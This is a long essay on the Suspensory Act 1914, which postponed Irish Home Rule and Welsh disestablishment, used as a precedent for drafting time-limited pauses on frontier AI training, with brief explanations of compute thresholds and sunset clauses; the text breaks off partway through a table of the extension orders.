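# The Suspensory Act 1914 as a precedent for time-limited pauses on frontier AI development

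## What was suspended in 1914, and what would an AI pause suspend?

The Suspensory Act 1914 postponed two other British laws: the Government of Ireland Act 1914, which would have given Ireland its own parliament within the United Kingdom, and the Welsh Church Act 1914. All three received royal assent on 18 September 1914, six weeks after Britain entered the First World War. Ministers presented the delay as lasting a year, or at most until the war ended. The Irish law never took effect. Parliament repealed it in 1920, by which time most of the people it was meant to satisfy no longer wanted what it offered.

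Some people now propose a temporary legal halt to the development of the most capable artificial intelligence. Anyone drafting such a halt has to decide how it will end without knowing what the world will look like by then. The drafters of the Suspensory Act faced the same difficulty in 1914, and their case is unusually well documented. The party leaders said publicly what they expected the delay to do, and a century of records shows what happened instead. It is still only one case, from a field far removed from computing.

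### Home Rule and the Parliament Act

Westminster had governed Ireland directly since the Act of Union of 1801. Home Rule meant giving Ireland its own legislature, which fell well short of independence. Conor Mulvagh, a historian at University College Dublin, writes in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online that the overwhelming majority of Irish voters demanded it between the elections of 1885 and 1918. H. H. Asquith, the Liberal prime minister, introduced the third Home Rule bill on 11 April 1912. It proposed a two-chamber Irish parliament with defined powers and, according to UK Parliament's *Third home rule Bill*, kept Westminster supreme over "all persons, matters, and things in Ireland". John Redmond, who led the Irish Parliamentary Party, was willing to accept these terms, but the Conservatives and Sinn Féin, a rival nationalist party, were not.

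The first two Home Rule bills had failed, in the House of Commons in 1886 and in the House of Lords in 1893. At that time the Lords could veto any bill outright. That changed after the election of January 1910, which left Redmond's 70 MPs holding the balance of power in the Commons. The Parliament Act removed the Lords' absolute veto in August 1911.

The Act replaced the veto with a power of delay. In the original wording, reprinted in the statute collection *George V*, the Commons had to pass the same bill in three successive sessions and send it to the Lords at least a month before each session ended. Two years had to pass between the bill's second reading in the first session (the Commons' vote on its principle) and its final passage in the third. If the Lords rejected it each time, it went to the king for assent without their consent. A bill counted as rejected if the Lords did not pass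 it, or if they amended it in ways the Commons refused. Only the Commons could stop the process, by directing that the bill should not go forward. According to Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024), Parliament cut the three sessions to two in 1949, and governments have used the procedure for only seven Acts. The first two on UK Parliament's list are the Irish and Welsh Acts of 1914.

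One condition caused particular trouble because it required the bill to stay the same from session to session, apart from changes made necessary by the passage of time and amendments from the Lords. A government that thought of a compromise halfway through could not simply add it. The *Parliament Act 1911* (1911) did let the Commons suggest further amendments, but those took effect only if the Lords agreed.

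The Commons passed the Home Rule bill on 16 January 1913 and again on 7 July, and the Lords rejected it both times, according to Centenaries Timeline's *30th January 1913*. The second time, the peers voted by 302 to 64 not to consider it until the government had put it to voters, according to Century Ireland, RTÉ's online historical newspaper. The Commons passed it a third time on 25 May 1914, by a majority of 77. Century Ireland's *Redmond proclaims the death of the Act of Union* (1914) reports that Redmond announced an Irish parliament was now as certain as the next day's sunrise. He had good legal grounds, since the bill needed no further vote, only the end of the session.

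### Ulster, the Amending Bill and the Conference

The most determined opposition came from Ulster, the northern province where Ireland's Protestants were most concentrated. Most of them were unionists, who wanted to keep the union with Britain as it was. On 28 September 1912 their leader, the barrister and MP Sir Edward Carson, was the first to sign a covenant against Home Rule. The Public Record Office of Northern Ireland (PRONI) puts the total at 471,414 signatories, including the women, who signed a parallel declaration. PRONI's *Ulster's Solemn League and Covenant* (2025) quotes the men's pledge to use "all means which may be found necessary" to defeat a "conspiracy" to set up a parliament in Dublin.

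Unionists founded a paramilitary force, the Ulster Volunteers, in January 1913, and nationalists responded with the Irish Volunteers that November. Both landed weapons from Germany, the unionists in April 1914 and the nationalists, in smaller quantities, on 26 July and 1 August. 1914-1918-online puts their combined strength by the summer of 1914 at close to 250,000, "on paper at least". The government could not count on the army, because in March 1914 officers at the Curragh, a camp southwest of Dublin, had threatened to refuse to impose Home Rule on Ulster. The Ulster Unionist Council had also drawn up plans for its own government.

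Both sides armed during the two years that the Parliament Act let the Lords delay the Home Rule bill. Delay alone did not cause this, since the unionists had signed their covenant before the Lords first voted. But everyone knew roughly when the bill would become law and could prepare for that date.

Asquith's government could no longer alter the first bill, so it tried to avert the danger by offering concessions in a second, the Amending Bill, which Lord Crewe introduced in the House of Lords on 23 June 1914. According to Century Ireland's *Ulster counties to vote on exclusion from Home Rule* (1914), any Ulster county could hold a poll within three months of the Act's passing, and a majority for exclusion would keep that county out of Home Rule for six years from the first meeting of the Irish parliament. Parliament would then reconsider whether the county should stay out. The Spectator,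 a London weekly sympathetic to the unionists, reckoned in *11 July 1914, Page 1* (1914) that four counties and the city of Belfast would opt out under this scheme, and that the rest of Ulster would come under Dublin.

The time limit was a large part of what unionists disliked. Lord Lansdowne, who led them in the Lords, compared it to a noose around Ulster's neck that the government could tighten whenever it liked. The Spectator's *11 July 1914* (1914) reports that his motion extended the excluded area to the whole province. The Spectator's *18 July 1914, Page 2* (1914) describes a different kind of delay, proposed by another peer, Lord Dunraven. His clause would have let ministers suspend the Home Rule Act by Order in Council, a legal order made in the monarch's name, until a commission had reported on Ireland's constitutional relations with the rest of the kingdom. Lord Morley answered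 for the government with some anger. Critics of the bill had thus raised the idea of passing Home Rule and then suspending it at least a fortnight before the war.

With the two Houses still in sharp disagreement, King George V called a conference at Buckingham Palace. *HC Deb 20 July 1914 vol 65 cc69-70* (1914), in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, lists two representatives each from the government, the opposition, the Ulster Unionists and the Irish Nationalists, with the Speaker of the Commons presiding. The king told them that his most responsible subjects were speaking of civil war. They met four times, from 21 to 24 July, and discussed which area to exclude. According to the Speaker's report in Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 1914 vol 65 cc897-8* (1914), they could not agree on one "either in principle or in detail".

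### The truce

Six days later the European crisis became more urgent than the Irish one. *Asquith's notes, 30 July 1914* (1914) record that Andrew Bonar Law, the Conservative leader, invited the prime minister to his house in Kensington. Bonar Law and Carson proposed postponing the Amending Bill because a public quarrel at home would weaken Britain's influence for peace abroad. Asquith consulted two colleagues and accepted. He then saw Redmond, who thought it an excellent chance to postpone the bill.

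That afternoon Asquith told the Commons that postponing the bill was "without prejudice to its future" and that the House would meanwhile take no controversial business. Bonar Law, speaking for Ulster as well as his party, agreed and added that the delay should not harm any side's interests. Hansard's *Government of Ireland (Amendment) Bill* records the whole, very short exchange. Nobody asked what "without prejudice" would require if the crisis continued past the end of the session.

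The truce's weak point was that it stopped the Amending Bill, which could not advance without debate, but not the Home Rule bill, which would become law without debate once the session closed. Asquith argued that leaving both sides as the war had found them meant letting the Home Rule bill go on to the statute book, since it would have got there anyway. Bonar Law argued that the two bills belonged together. He said Asquith had promised not to send the Home Rule bill for royal assent until the Commons had dealt with the Amending Bill, and that a truce meant the whole controversy stood still. Hansard's *HC Deb 15 September 1914 vol 66 cc881-920* (1914) records both positions, and each is a reasonable reading of the words of 30 July. Asquith conceded that he had intended to settle the Amending Bill first, but said the war had made this impossible and that a new amending bill in the next session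 would honour the promise in substance. At the end of his reply, Bonar Law led his party out of the chamber.

According to the National Secular Society's *Disestablishment in Wales*, the Welsh Church Act, the other law that Parliament suspended, ended the Church of England's position as the established church in Wales, took away part of its endowments, and took effect in 1920. It had no amending bill, and no private army had formed over it. Asquith's reason for delaying it was that churchgoers would have had to raise replacement funds while the war was already straining their incomes.

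### What an AI pause would suspend

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program and work through technical problems across many subjects. An unchanged model drops behind the frontier when better ones appear, so a law forbidding frontier AI needs a measurable definition of it.

Most proposals measure the training run, the computation that produces a model. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers. During training, a program repeatedly has the model predict text or attempt tasks, compares the results with what the model should have produced, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. For a frontier model, this can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The finished model is a file that its developer can copy, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training did. A pause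 would normally target training because large runs are slow, expensive and concentrated in a small number of data centres, whereas finished models may already be widely used.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations such as multiplications, above which a rule applies. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in about twelve days and 10^26 in a little under four months. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, though crossing that level brings extra duties and not a ban. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, but an inspector can estimate a training run's computation in advance from the chips and the schedule. However, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less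 computation, so a threshold fixed this year may, in a few years, let through models as capable as those it was written to stop.

A pause, or moratorium, is a legal or agreed halt to an activity that is meant to be temporary. Asquith, Bonar Law and Redmond all used the word "moratorium" in the debate of 15 September, but they applied it to different things. Supporters of an AI pause usually want time for safety research or for governments to agree on rules. How the pause ends is a separate choice. A sunset clause ends a law on a stated date unless legislators renew it. An ending condition is an event or finding that ends the pause, as Lord Dunraven's commission report would have done. Because a condition may never be met, a drafter can add a long-stop date, by which the pause ends even if the condition is still unmet.

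There is also the question of what the law provides if the pause ends and nobody has acted. Drafters can easily overlook this default, but much of the dispute over the six-year exclusion was about Ulster's position in the seventh year.

In 1914 Parliament suspended a law that had not yet taken effect, and Westminster went on governing Ireland as before. An AI pause would instead use a law to stop something companies are already doing. In both cases, other developments continue during the suspension. During the Irish one, an armed rebellion, the Easter Rising, broke out in Dublin in 1916, and Sinn Féin, which by then stood for a republic, crushed Redmond's old party in the 1918 election. During a halt to large training runs, chip production and research into cheaper training methods would continue, as would the work of developers beyond the law's reach.

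## What did the Suspensory Act say, and what was the rival plan?

The *Suspensory Act, 1914* (1914) delays two Acts, one on Irish Home Rule and the other on Welsh disestablishment. For twelve months from their passing, nobody may take steps to put Irish Home Rule into operation, and the date of Welsh disestablishment is postponed. If "the present war" has not ended by then, the delay continues until a later date that ministers may fix by Order in Council, no later than the end of the war. The two Acts then take effect on their own terms.

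Asquith introduced the suspensory bill on 15 September, three days before the Irish and Welsh bills received royal assent. Because those bills were not yet law, a second subsection defined the Acts to be suspended as any with those titles that became law in the current session. One MP objected that Parliament could not use one bill to suspend another. Hansard records that the chair overruled him because a consolidation bill could repeal an Act moments after that Act had received assent. The list of assents for 18 September in Hansard (1914) puts the Suspensory Act before both Acts it suspended.

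### How the clause worked

The twelve months were a minimum and did not depend on the war. If peace had come in November 1914, Home Rule would still have waited until the following September. Lord St Aldwyn, a Unionist peer who examined the wording closely, said he did not know why the government had chosen twelve months. He supposed that one reason for the delay was the difficulty of getting an Amending Bill through Parliament in wartime (Hansard, 1914).

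Once the year was up, ministers could extend the suspension but did not have to. The Act required no vote in Parliament, did not limit the number of extensions and set no condition except that the war was still on. Read literally, it would have let Home Rule begin to take effect during the war if ministers had made no order. Reginald McKenna, the home secretary, defended this looseness on 17 September while resisting a longer fixed delay for the Welsh Church. He said that nobody could tell whether the country would need a short postponement, a long one or none a year later, and that the government would be free to decide then (Hansard, 1914). That is a sensible argument for deciding late, but the arrangement also left the decision to ministers alone.

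The suspension's outer limit was the end of the war, which the Act did not define. It could have meant an armistice, the signing of a peace treaty or the treaty's ratification, and there might be several treaties. Asquith raised this problem only against his opponents. When Unionists offered to prolong the existing Parliament until the Irish question could be settled, he objected that the war's conclusion was a "vague, indeterminate, and perhaps disputable date", as Hansard reports, although his own bill relied on the same date. None of the Lords' amendments to the bill addressed the problem.

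The Act suspended Irish Home Rule entirely, but for Wales it postponed only the date of disestablishment, and the commissioners who were to sort out the Church's property could start work at once. The Lords voted to give Wales the same complete standstill as Ireland, but the Commons refused.

What would happen on expiry depended on the suspended Acts themselves. St Aldwyn explained in Hansard that the Irish Act was to start on the first Tuesday of the eighth month after its passing, or on a day up to seven months later, and that the Irish parliament had to meet within four months of that Tuesday. The suspension only added a delay before this timetable, so the default, if Parliament did nothing more, was a Dublin parliament for the whole island, including Ulster. The Suspensory Act did not mention the Amending Bill. The government itself did not think the default workable. Lord Haldane, the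 Lord Chancellor, admitted in the Lords that Home Rule in its present form was "inapplicable" to Ulster, according to Hansard (1914).

### Lansdowne's bill and two other suggestions

Lord Lansdowne put forward his own plan, the Controversial Legislation (Suspension during War) Bill (Hansard, 1914), in the Lords on 14 September, a day before Asquith introduced his. Under Lansdowne's plan, Home Rule and the Welsh measure would have remained bills. In the first session after the war, he said, Parliament would take them up exactly where it had left them (Hansard, 1914). The Lords passed his bill on 15 September, but it had no prospect of passing the Commons, where the government had a majority.

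Lord Crewe, who led for the government in the Lords, said both Lansdowne's bill and the government's declared a moratorium. Bonar Law said the government should have had "a real moratorium", by which he meant postponing the whole controversy, including royal assent. The government was content to postpone the law's operation.

Crewe told the Lords that the choice between the two plans made "no practical difference" during the war, since neither would let a Dublin parliament meet before peace came (Hansard, 1914). He worried that afterwards a government might lose office over its conduct of the war, the peace terms or war taxes, with an election due by late 1915. Home Rule would then be dropped, or reduced to provincial councils with trivial powers, though voters had given no sign of changing their minds about Ireland. Crewe also found a drafting fault. The Parliament Act protected a bill only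 across consecutive sessions, so the bills would lose their progress if another session came between.

Lansdowne was willing to correct the drafting. To deal with the election, he offered to extend the existing Parliament from five years to six. Bonar Law made a similar offer in the Commons. Lord Monteagle, a southern Unionist who agreed with Lansdowne that assent should wait, doubted that this would satisfy the Nationalists, because a government could also change without an election.

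Lansdowne also pointed out that ministers had changed their argument. When Unionists had complained that voters never approved Home Rule, ministers had answered that an election would probably come before it took effect and that a new government could deal with it freely. Now they wanted the bill on the statute book so that a new government would be less free. He was right about the inconsistency, but the difference between a bill and an Act was still substantial. A hostile government would have had to pass its own repeal through both Houses to undo the Act, whereas it could have stopped Lansdowne's frozen bill with a single Commons vote.

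Earl Russell, who supported the government, said that if Lansdowne really meant to keep the bills where they stood, he should provide for them to go automatically for royal assent as soon as peace was concluded. The bills were ready to become law now, he argued, and waiting through another session would set them back. Russell meant this as a debating point, but Monteagle took it up as a serious way round the deadlock, a compromise fair to both sides. Hansard records no reply to Monteagle, and the House went straight on to give Lansdowne's bill its first reading.

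William O'Brien, an MP for Cork who led a small nationalist group opposed to Redmond's, proposed passing Home Rule at once, then using a one-clause bill to keep it from operating until a representative conference, beginning with a purely Irish one, had reconsidered how Ireland should be governed. Lord Dunraven had proposed a similar clause in July, and the Lords had accepted it without a vote, according to Century Ireland's *Home Rule Amending Bill passes through House of Lords*. O'Brien set no deadline for the conference. He thought the existing scheme would need rewriting anyway, because war taxation would leave its financial provisions badly out of date.

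| Plan | Home Rule during the war | Afterwards, if nobody intervened | Who would have had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | An Act, suspended | Takes effect throughout Ireland | Unionists, to exclude Ulster or repeal the Act |
| Lansdowne | A bill, held at its existing stage | Resumes, and becomes law at the end of the next session | Home Rulers, to keep the Commons until then |
| Russell | A bill, awaiting assent | Becomes law at the peace, then starts on its own timetable | Unionists, to amend or repeal it |
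| O'Brien | An Act, suspended | Stays suspended until a conference has reconsidered it | Home Rulers, to get the conference held |

The government's plan gave Home Rulers the advantage when the suspension ended, because they would get the result they wanted, at least on paper, if nobody acted. O'Brien's plan gave the advantage to anyone content with the Union, who could benefit if a conference never met or never finished. The outcome of Lansdowne's plan depended on who controlled the Commons after the war, which nobody could know. Russell's plan would have given Nationalists nearly the same legal security as the government's, and given Unionists the whole war to discuss an Amending Bill before Home Rule became law. It would not have guaranteed Unionists that such a bill would pass, or given Redmond an Act to show Irish recruits in September 1914. Having an Act to show mattered a great deal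 to ministers, who were also thinking of Irish opinion in the United States and the dominions.

### The test both sides accepted

The two parties judged these plans by the same standard. Asquith had said on 31 August that no party should "gain advantage or should suffer prejudice" from the suspension of domestic quarrels. Bonar Law had answered that the war should leave nobody worse off, and Lansdowne told the Lords that he entirely accepted the principle. But applying it meant deciding what each party's position had been when the war began, and they disagreed about that.

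Asquith's speech of 31 August could support either view. According to Hansard (1914), he said that the government still intended to put both bills on the statute book before the session closed. He also said it would be most unfair to end the session suddenly as though there had never been an Amending Bill.

Ministers started from the legal position that both bills were about to become law. Haldane argued that putting them on the statute book therefore preserved the existing state of affairs, while Lansdowne's bill would take from the Nationalists something that was already virtually theirs. Crewe said that if Lansdowne's bill passed, Unionists all over Ireland could reasonably light bonfires to celebrate the defeat of Home Rule. According to Hansard, Lansdowne replied that there would be plenty of bonfires in the other three provinces if the government had its way.

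The Unionists argued from the balance of political strength in July, when Ulster had a volunteer army and was about to set up a provisional government, and ministers had found no way to impose Home Rule there. Lansdowne complained that the Nationalists would now get without a struggle what would otherwise have taken a serious one. Lord Curzon, a former viceroy of India, spoke for the Unionist peers on 16 September. According to Hansard, he said that Ulster had offered its forces to the country and would have to keep up its efforts throughout the war just to finish, if possible, in the position it had held a few weeks earlier.

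Crewe replied that putting the bill on the statute book gave the Nationalists a "purely moral advantage", because Ulster feared rule from Dublin and the suspension held that off. Ulster's volunteers, he said, would be home before the law could operate. Lord Dunraven pointed out that they could go to the front certain of finding no Dublin parliament when they returned, while nationalist volunteers could not be certain that Home Rule would survive a long war. Redmond thought his own side was the loser. He told the Commons that without the war Home Rule would have become law and taken effect immediately, so a delay of a year or more was "a severe disadvantage".

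Bonar Law countered that his party's plan would leave the government better off than in July, since the war had made it stronger in the country and it would keep all its powers under the Parliament Act. He conceded that an election might have put the Nationalists in a worse position, and said he had therefore offered to postpone it.

The legal baseline was easier to establish, but it left out the Amending Bill, and ministers disagreed about whether that bill would have passed. On 14 September Crewe said it was clear that it would have passed in some form. The next day Asquith called its prospects "extremely remote". If Crewe was right, the Unionists had lost a concession they would probably have won, and the government's plan failed the test. If Asquith was right, the country had been heading in July for an unamended Home Rule Act and an armed confrontation in Ulster, and nobody could say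 which side would have ended up better off. Asquith conceded that no party could end the war in exactly the position it had held at the start.

### Two pledges outside the Act

Asquith gave two assurances to make up for the missing Amending Bill. The government would introduce a new one in the next session, before Home Rule could come into operation, and it would never agree to coerce Ulster. He called the use of force for that purpose "an absolutely unthinkable thing". He presented the first assurance as an integral part of his policy, but neither appeared in the Suspensory Bill. When an MP asked whether the Amending Bill would be an agreed one, he said he did not know.

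Ministers described the first pledge in different ways. Asquith promised that Home Rule would not start until Parliament had had "the fullest opportunity" to amend it, which Parliament could have and still fail to agree. Crewe went further the same day, saying, according to Hansard, that there should be no attempt to bring the Act into operation until an Amending Bill had passed. He had already qualified the second pledge, explaining that the government would not force a political system on an unwilling part of Ireland but could not promise to keep the police and army out of any violence there.

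Crewe thought the two pledges reinforced each other. The Act would cover all of Ireland, Ulster would not accept it, and the government would not use force. He argued in Hansard that this combination was the "surest guarantee" that Parliament would have to amend the Act before it could operate. His reasoning fails if one party is content to leave the Act suspended, or if the parties cannot agree on an amendment, as had happened at the Buckingham Palace conference in July.

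Curzon raised this difficulty on 16 September. He said that Unionists would discuss the new bill "with a halter round our necks", because Home Rule would already be law. He asked whether ministers would enforce Home Rule without the new bill if Unionists could not accept it, and in which parts of Ireland. Lord Beauchamp, who replied for the government, repeated the assurances about Ulster but did not answer.

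Crewe and Redmond had meanwhile suggested that the new bill might not exclude any part of Ulster. Crewe thought some other safeguard for the Protestant minority might do instead, and Redmond hoped for a measure on "very different and more hopeful lines". The Unionists had demanded an Amending Bill to get exclusion, but the promise of one now gave them little assurance that they would get exclusion.

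### The walk-out and Redmond's acceptance

Asquith had made one more attempt at a bargain on 7 September, when he sent Bonar Law a handwritten note containing two suggestions. The first was the plan that became the Suspensory Act. The second, as Curzon later described it, would have excluded part of northern Ireland. The Unionist leaders rejected the first and accepted the second. But Asquith had warned in the note that he doubted most of his supporters would agree to the second, and the government dropped it.

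This made Bonar Law's speech on 15 September angrier. He cleared the government of bad faith over the Welsh bill, which had finished all its stages in the Commons, and concentrated on Ireland. He said Asquith had broken his promise about the first Amending Bill and was now offering a promise of another in its place. He read out Asquith's recent dismissal of a promise Germany had made while preparing to violate a treaty. Several Liberals shouted at him. According to Hansard, he then promised his party's unconditional support for the war, and for Ulster in whatever steps it thought necessary to defend its rights. He said continuing the debate would be indecent and walked out, followed by the Unionist members.

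The Commons passed the Suspensory Bill through every stage that day, without amendment and with the opposition benches empty. The Unionists used their majority in the Lords to adjourn the debate on the Home Rule Bill, by 93 votes to 29. Lansdowne said they preferred this to rejecting the bill because they would have passed it if an adequate Amending Bill had accompanied it. Under the Parliament Act, the vote could not stop Home Rule from becoming law.

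Redmond accepted the delay and disclaimed any party triumph. He thought it absurd to suppose that Ireland could set up a new government and parliament while everyone was preoccupied with the war, and he believed the interval might do good. Above all, he wanted self-government for the whole of Ireland, without the loss of "a single sod of Irish soil", and he wanted no county to be forced into it. He admitted that these aims were incompatible at present, but he expected them to become compatible after some months in which Catholics and Protestants fought side by side abroad and drilled together at home. When Beauchamp used the same argument in the Lords the next day, Lord Midleton, a Unionist peer with estates in Ireland, replied, according to Hansard, that Englishmen and Irishmen had already been fighting side by side for many years, and asked why it should change their views now.

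## Did the Act assume a short war?

The parliamentary record gives little support to the idea that the Suspensory Act assumed a short war. In the debates on the bill, no minister predicted one, and several speakers warned that the war might go on for years. A common account nevertheless holds that ministers chose the Act's twelve-month term because they expected the war to be over within a year or so, and did not know what to do when it lasted more than four.

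### What Parliament heard

When Asquith introduced the bill on 15 September, he told the Commons that no one could foresee when the war would end, and that its end might be "indefinitely postponed and delayed", as Hansard records. He relied on this point to answer the Unionist offer to put off the 1915 election by a year, which works only if the fighting might continue past the end of 1916. He was therefore treating a war of more than two years as a real possibility.

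William O'Brien went further in the same debate. He said the bill would suspend Home Rule for the whole war, which might be long, and that this could mean suspending it "for ever". He still accepted the delay. In the Lords the next day, according to Hansard, Curzon spoke of a war of "two years or three years", and Crewe said ministers knew "practically nothing" about its probable length or the taxes that would follow.

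The Lords wanted to give the Welsh Church six months on top of the government's twelve, but the longer the war lasted, the less peacetime the Church would have to raise money. McKenna gave two examples on 17 September (Hansard, 1914). If the war ended after three months, he said, the Church would have fifteen months of peace in which to raise money. If it lasted a year and left churchgoers much poorer, the Church would have only six.

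McKenna did not mention that the same arithmetic applied to Ireland under his own government's clause. A three-month war would have left nine months of peace to settle the Amending Bill before the suspension ended. A war of a year or more would have left only the months that the Home Rule Act allowed for setting up the new parliament.

Each of these speakers had his own purpose. Asquith wanted a reason to refuse the Unionist offer, McKenna wanted to avoid a fixed concession, O'Brien was promoting his conference, and Curzon was describing Ulster's burden. The wording of the clause is better evidence than their speeches. It set a twelve-month minimum, which would matter only if the war ended within a year, and allowed the suspension to be extended if the war lasted longer. Including both provisions suggests that the drafters were unsure whether the war would end within a year.

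Some politicians' remarks suggest that they expected a shorter delay. Redmond spoke of "an interval of some months", a Welsh Liberal MP agreed to wait for what he called a short and reasonable time, and Asquith promised the new Amending Bill for the next session. But the Welsh MP understood that ministers could extend the delay a year later if they needed to, and Redmond also described it as lasting "a year or more".

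### "Over by Christmas"

Historians have changed their minds about how widely people expected a short war in 1914. In *The failure of peace by negotiation in 1917* (1991), David Stevenson stated the older consensus that governments had gone to war on advice that the fighting would be "fierce but short". Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, traces that consensus to the 1970s and 1980s and argues that the evidence does not support it for the leaders of any major power.

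Morgan-Owen's case is particularly strong for Britain. Britain could send only a small army to France at once, and ministers began raising a mass army that could not be ready until well into 1915, with remarkably little political opposition. The Admiralty ordered warships that would enter service in mid-1915 at the earliest, and requisitioned millions of tons of merchant shipping. Morgan-Owen concludes that British leaders assumed a long war and thought it would probably suit them. That may be a little too strong, since a government can prepare for a long war without expecting one. Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty, proposed in August to review the whole position after six months, which suggests he was unsure how long the war would last.

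These accounts usually present Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, as the one man who foresaw a long war. Publicly, he told the Lords on 25 August that the new recruits were enlisting for three years or the war, whichever was shorter, and that no one could predict its length "with any certainty" (Hansard, 1914). Privately, he told the Cabinet to expect at least three years. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, later wrote that this had seemed to most of them "unlikely, if not incredible" (quoted on the military history site Weapons and Warfare). Lord Esher, a courtier with close army connections, remembered officers about to leave for France saying goodbye for three months, or six at the longest, according to *Lord Kitchener's Prophecy* in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive.

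These memories are evidence against Morgan-Owen's view, although both men wrote with hindsight. They are weaker evidence that the Cabinet expected peace within twelve months, because a minister who found a three-year war incredible could still have expected one of eighteen months, or had no settled view.

The phrase "over by Christmas" doesn't help much either. Robert Graves recalled in his 1929 memoir that the newspapers had predicted this, but ACS's cricket history *Dimming of the Day* notes that a source for the phrase is hard to pin down. One source from December 1914 is Papers Past's *How Long?*, which quotes Curzon as "shocked" to read in the papers that some people thought the war would end by Christmas. He expected more than one Christmas to pass before the soldiers came home, so he meant his estimate of two or three years seriously. The same article describes a fairly general prediction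 in England that the fighting would stop by Christmas, and cites a major-general who thought economic pressure ruled out a war of two or three years.

Some people did say at the time that the war would be over by Christmas. Curzon used the idea as a rebuke, which fits Morgan-Owen's account, based on research by the historian Stuart Hallifax, that such talk arose as a criticism of men who had not enlisted.

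Hallifax's own study of Essex, *Citizens at War* (2010), makes careless optimism look unlikely by the time of the bill. It found that people there met the outbreak of war with more anxiety than enthusiasm. On the Bank Holiday Monday, the day before Britain declared war, the seaside town of Clacton had about two-thirds as many visitors as the year before. At the end of August, about two weeks before Asquith introduced the bill, came news of the army's costly retreat from Mons, in Belgium, and with it a much stronger belief that Britain was fighting an evil enemy and had to win. This evidence does not show how long people in Essex thought the war would last.

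*A Great Speech* (1914), an editorial in Wellington's *Dominion* on Kitchener's address to the Lords, doubted that so enormous a war could last long but approved of his providing for that possibility, "however remote". Many ministers probably held a similar view. Even if the Cabinet thought a long war improbable, it wrote a clause that allowed for one.

### What the plan did depend on

McKenna told the Commons that the Irish suspension, unlike the Welsh one, rested on the need to consider an Amending Bill. The delay was supposed to make a settlement possible, and whether it could depended much more on Irish politics than on how long the war lasted.

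Ministers assumed that an Amending Bill would be easier to agree later. Asquith said that under the new conditions created by the war it "may have a better chance" of winning general consent. His opponent Bonar Law said he had thought the war might lead to a federal system for the whole Empire, within which the Irish difficulty would shrink and be easily solved. But he believed the government had spoiled that prospect, because Ulster would feel cheated for years and perhaps generations. Curzon expected the quarrel to return more bitter than before, just when an exhausted country most needed its citizens to work together.

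There was also no shared view of what the bill should do. Redmond and the Unionists still disagreed about whether it should exclude anyone, and O'Brien said that the division of Ireland was the one concession he would never make.

The hope of agreement depended heavily on the belief that fighting side by side would reconcile the two Irish camps. When Midleton doubted this, Beauchamp replied that the Home Rule question had never been so acute. That was true, but it was at least as good a reason to expect the bitterness to last.

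The predicted reconciliation also required the two camps to serve together. In the same speech, Redmond admitted that he had appealed to the Ulster Volunteers a month earlier to let his men stand beside them and had received no response. The War Office had not responded either to his request that it arm and train the nationalist volunteers. He repeated the appeal to Ulster and remained hopeful.

Everyone at Westminster assumed that the same parties would still speak for Ireland when the suspension ended. Redmond dismissed the people campaigning against enlistment as a "little group of men" who had never belonged to the constitutional party. He had good reason to think them marginal. The historian Catriona Pennell writes in 1914-1918-Online's *Making Sense of the War (Great Britain and Ireland)* that Redmond's party represented most Irish nationalists in 1914.

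On 20 September, two days after the Act became law, Redmond urged the Irish Volunteers to serve wherever the fighting was. The force split, and most of its members stayed with him. According to Pennell in 1914-1918-Online, the minority who left later led a revolution to which the whole idea of Home Rule was irrelevant.

Asquith had seen that waiting could cost Redmond support. He argued against the Unionist plan because an indefinite postponement would leave the Irish people in "unendurable suspense". He evidently thought putting the Act on the statute book would spare them this, although his own plan left them just as uncertain about when their parliament would meet.

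The drafters also relied on people being able to recognise the end of the war, which they made the outer limit of the suspension without defining it. Kitchener's recruits would serve until the war ended or for three years, whichever came first, so they would be released even if the war dragged on or nobody could agree that it was over. The suspension of Home Rule had no such long-stop date. The Bishop of St Davids told the Lords on 16 September that the other emergency laws of those weeks ran for the war and six months afterwards. A similar margin would have given politicians some time at peace before the suspension lapsed, though it would not have settled when the war ended.

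### The date and everything else

Ministers could use an Order in Council to change only the date. This let them keep a Dublin parliament from meeting for as long as the war lasted, so the Act still worked if they misjudged the war's length. But a later date would not restore Redmond's following if he lost it. Any change of substance, such as excluding a county or revising the financial clauses that O'Brien expected war taxation to make ludicrous, needed a new Act, and therefore the kind of agreement that the parties had failed to reach in July.

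Some ministers saw that a long war might affect more than the timetable. Haldane told the Lords that the war "may last a considerable time" and that unforeseeable circumstances might then make a great difference. But he was discussing the Welsh Church's money, and he offered only to keep an open mind about reconsidering it. Beauchamp predicted great changes in Ireland, but assumed they would all be towards goodwill. The government had provided for the possibility that it was wrong about the length of the war, but not that it was wrong about Irish opinion.

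The two mistakes are connected, since a longer war gives opinions and leaders more time to change. Redmond's hopes were most plausible over the "some months" he mentioned. If peace had come in the summer of 1915, the men who had negotiated at Buckingham Palace might well have met again with much the same supporters. The common account is therefore partly right, because the political plan suited a short war better than a long one, even though the clause could work for either.

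Curzon predicted that the Irish and Welsh measures would fail even if the war was short. He told the peers that neither could ever come into operation in its present form, and that getting a bill on to the statute book was very different from making it work. He said his party would take up Ulster's cause again once peace came, however long that took.

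## How did a one-year suspension last six years?

Ministers extended the suspension of Home Rule eleven times, by six months each time, and the Act never required them to ask Parliament. They made the first extension on 14 September 1915, four days before the original twelve months ran out. The Order, published in the government's official newspaper (London Gazette, 1915), barred any steps to put Home Rule into operation until eighteen months after the Act's passing, unless the war ended sooner, and allowed ministers to set a later date. The same Order postponed Welsh disestablishment until the end of the war. Ministers could have done the same for Home Rule, but they chose to extend its suspension six months at a time.

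The Orders give no reason for this except the standard phrase that a further extension was "expedient". The later ones don't give dates. Each lists the earlier Orders and adds a period to the total. The tenth, in The London Gazette (1920), runs for six months after "the eighteen months and eight periods of six months" already used. The end dates below are counted from 18 September 1914, when the Home Rule Act became law. The fourth column shows how many days remained in the existing suspension when ministers renewed it.

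| Order | Made on | Suspension extended to | Days to spare | Events since the previous Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 September 1915 | 18 March 1916 | 4 | Unionists join a coalition government, May 1915 |
| 2 | 29 February 1916 | 18 September 1916 | 18 | Conscription begins in Great Britain but not Ireland |
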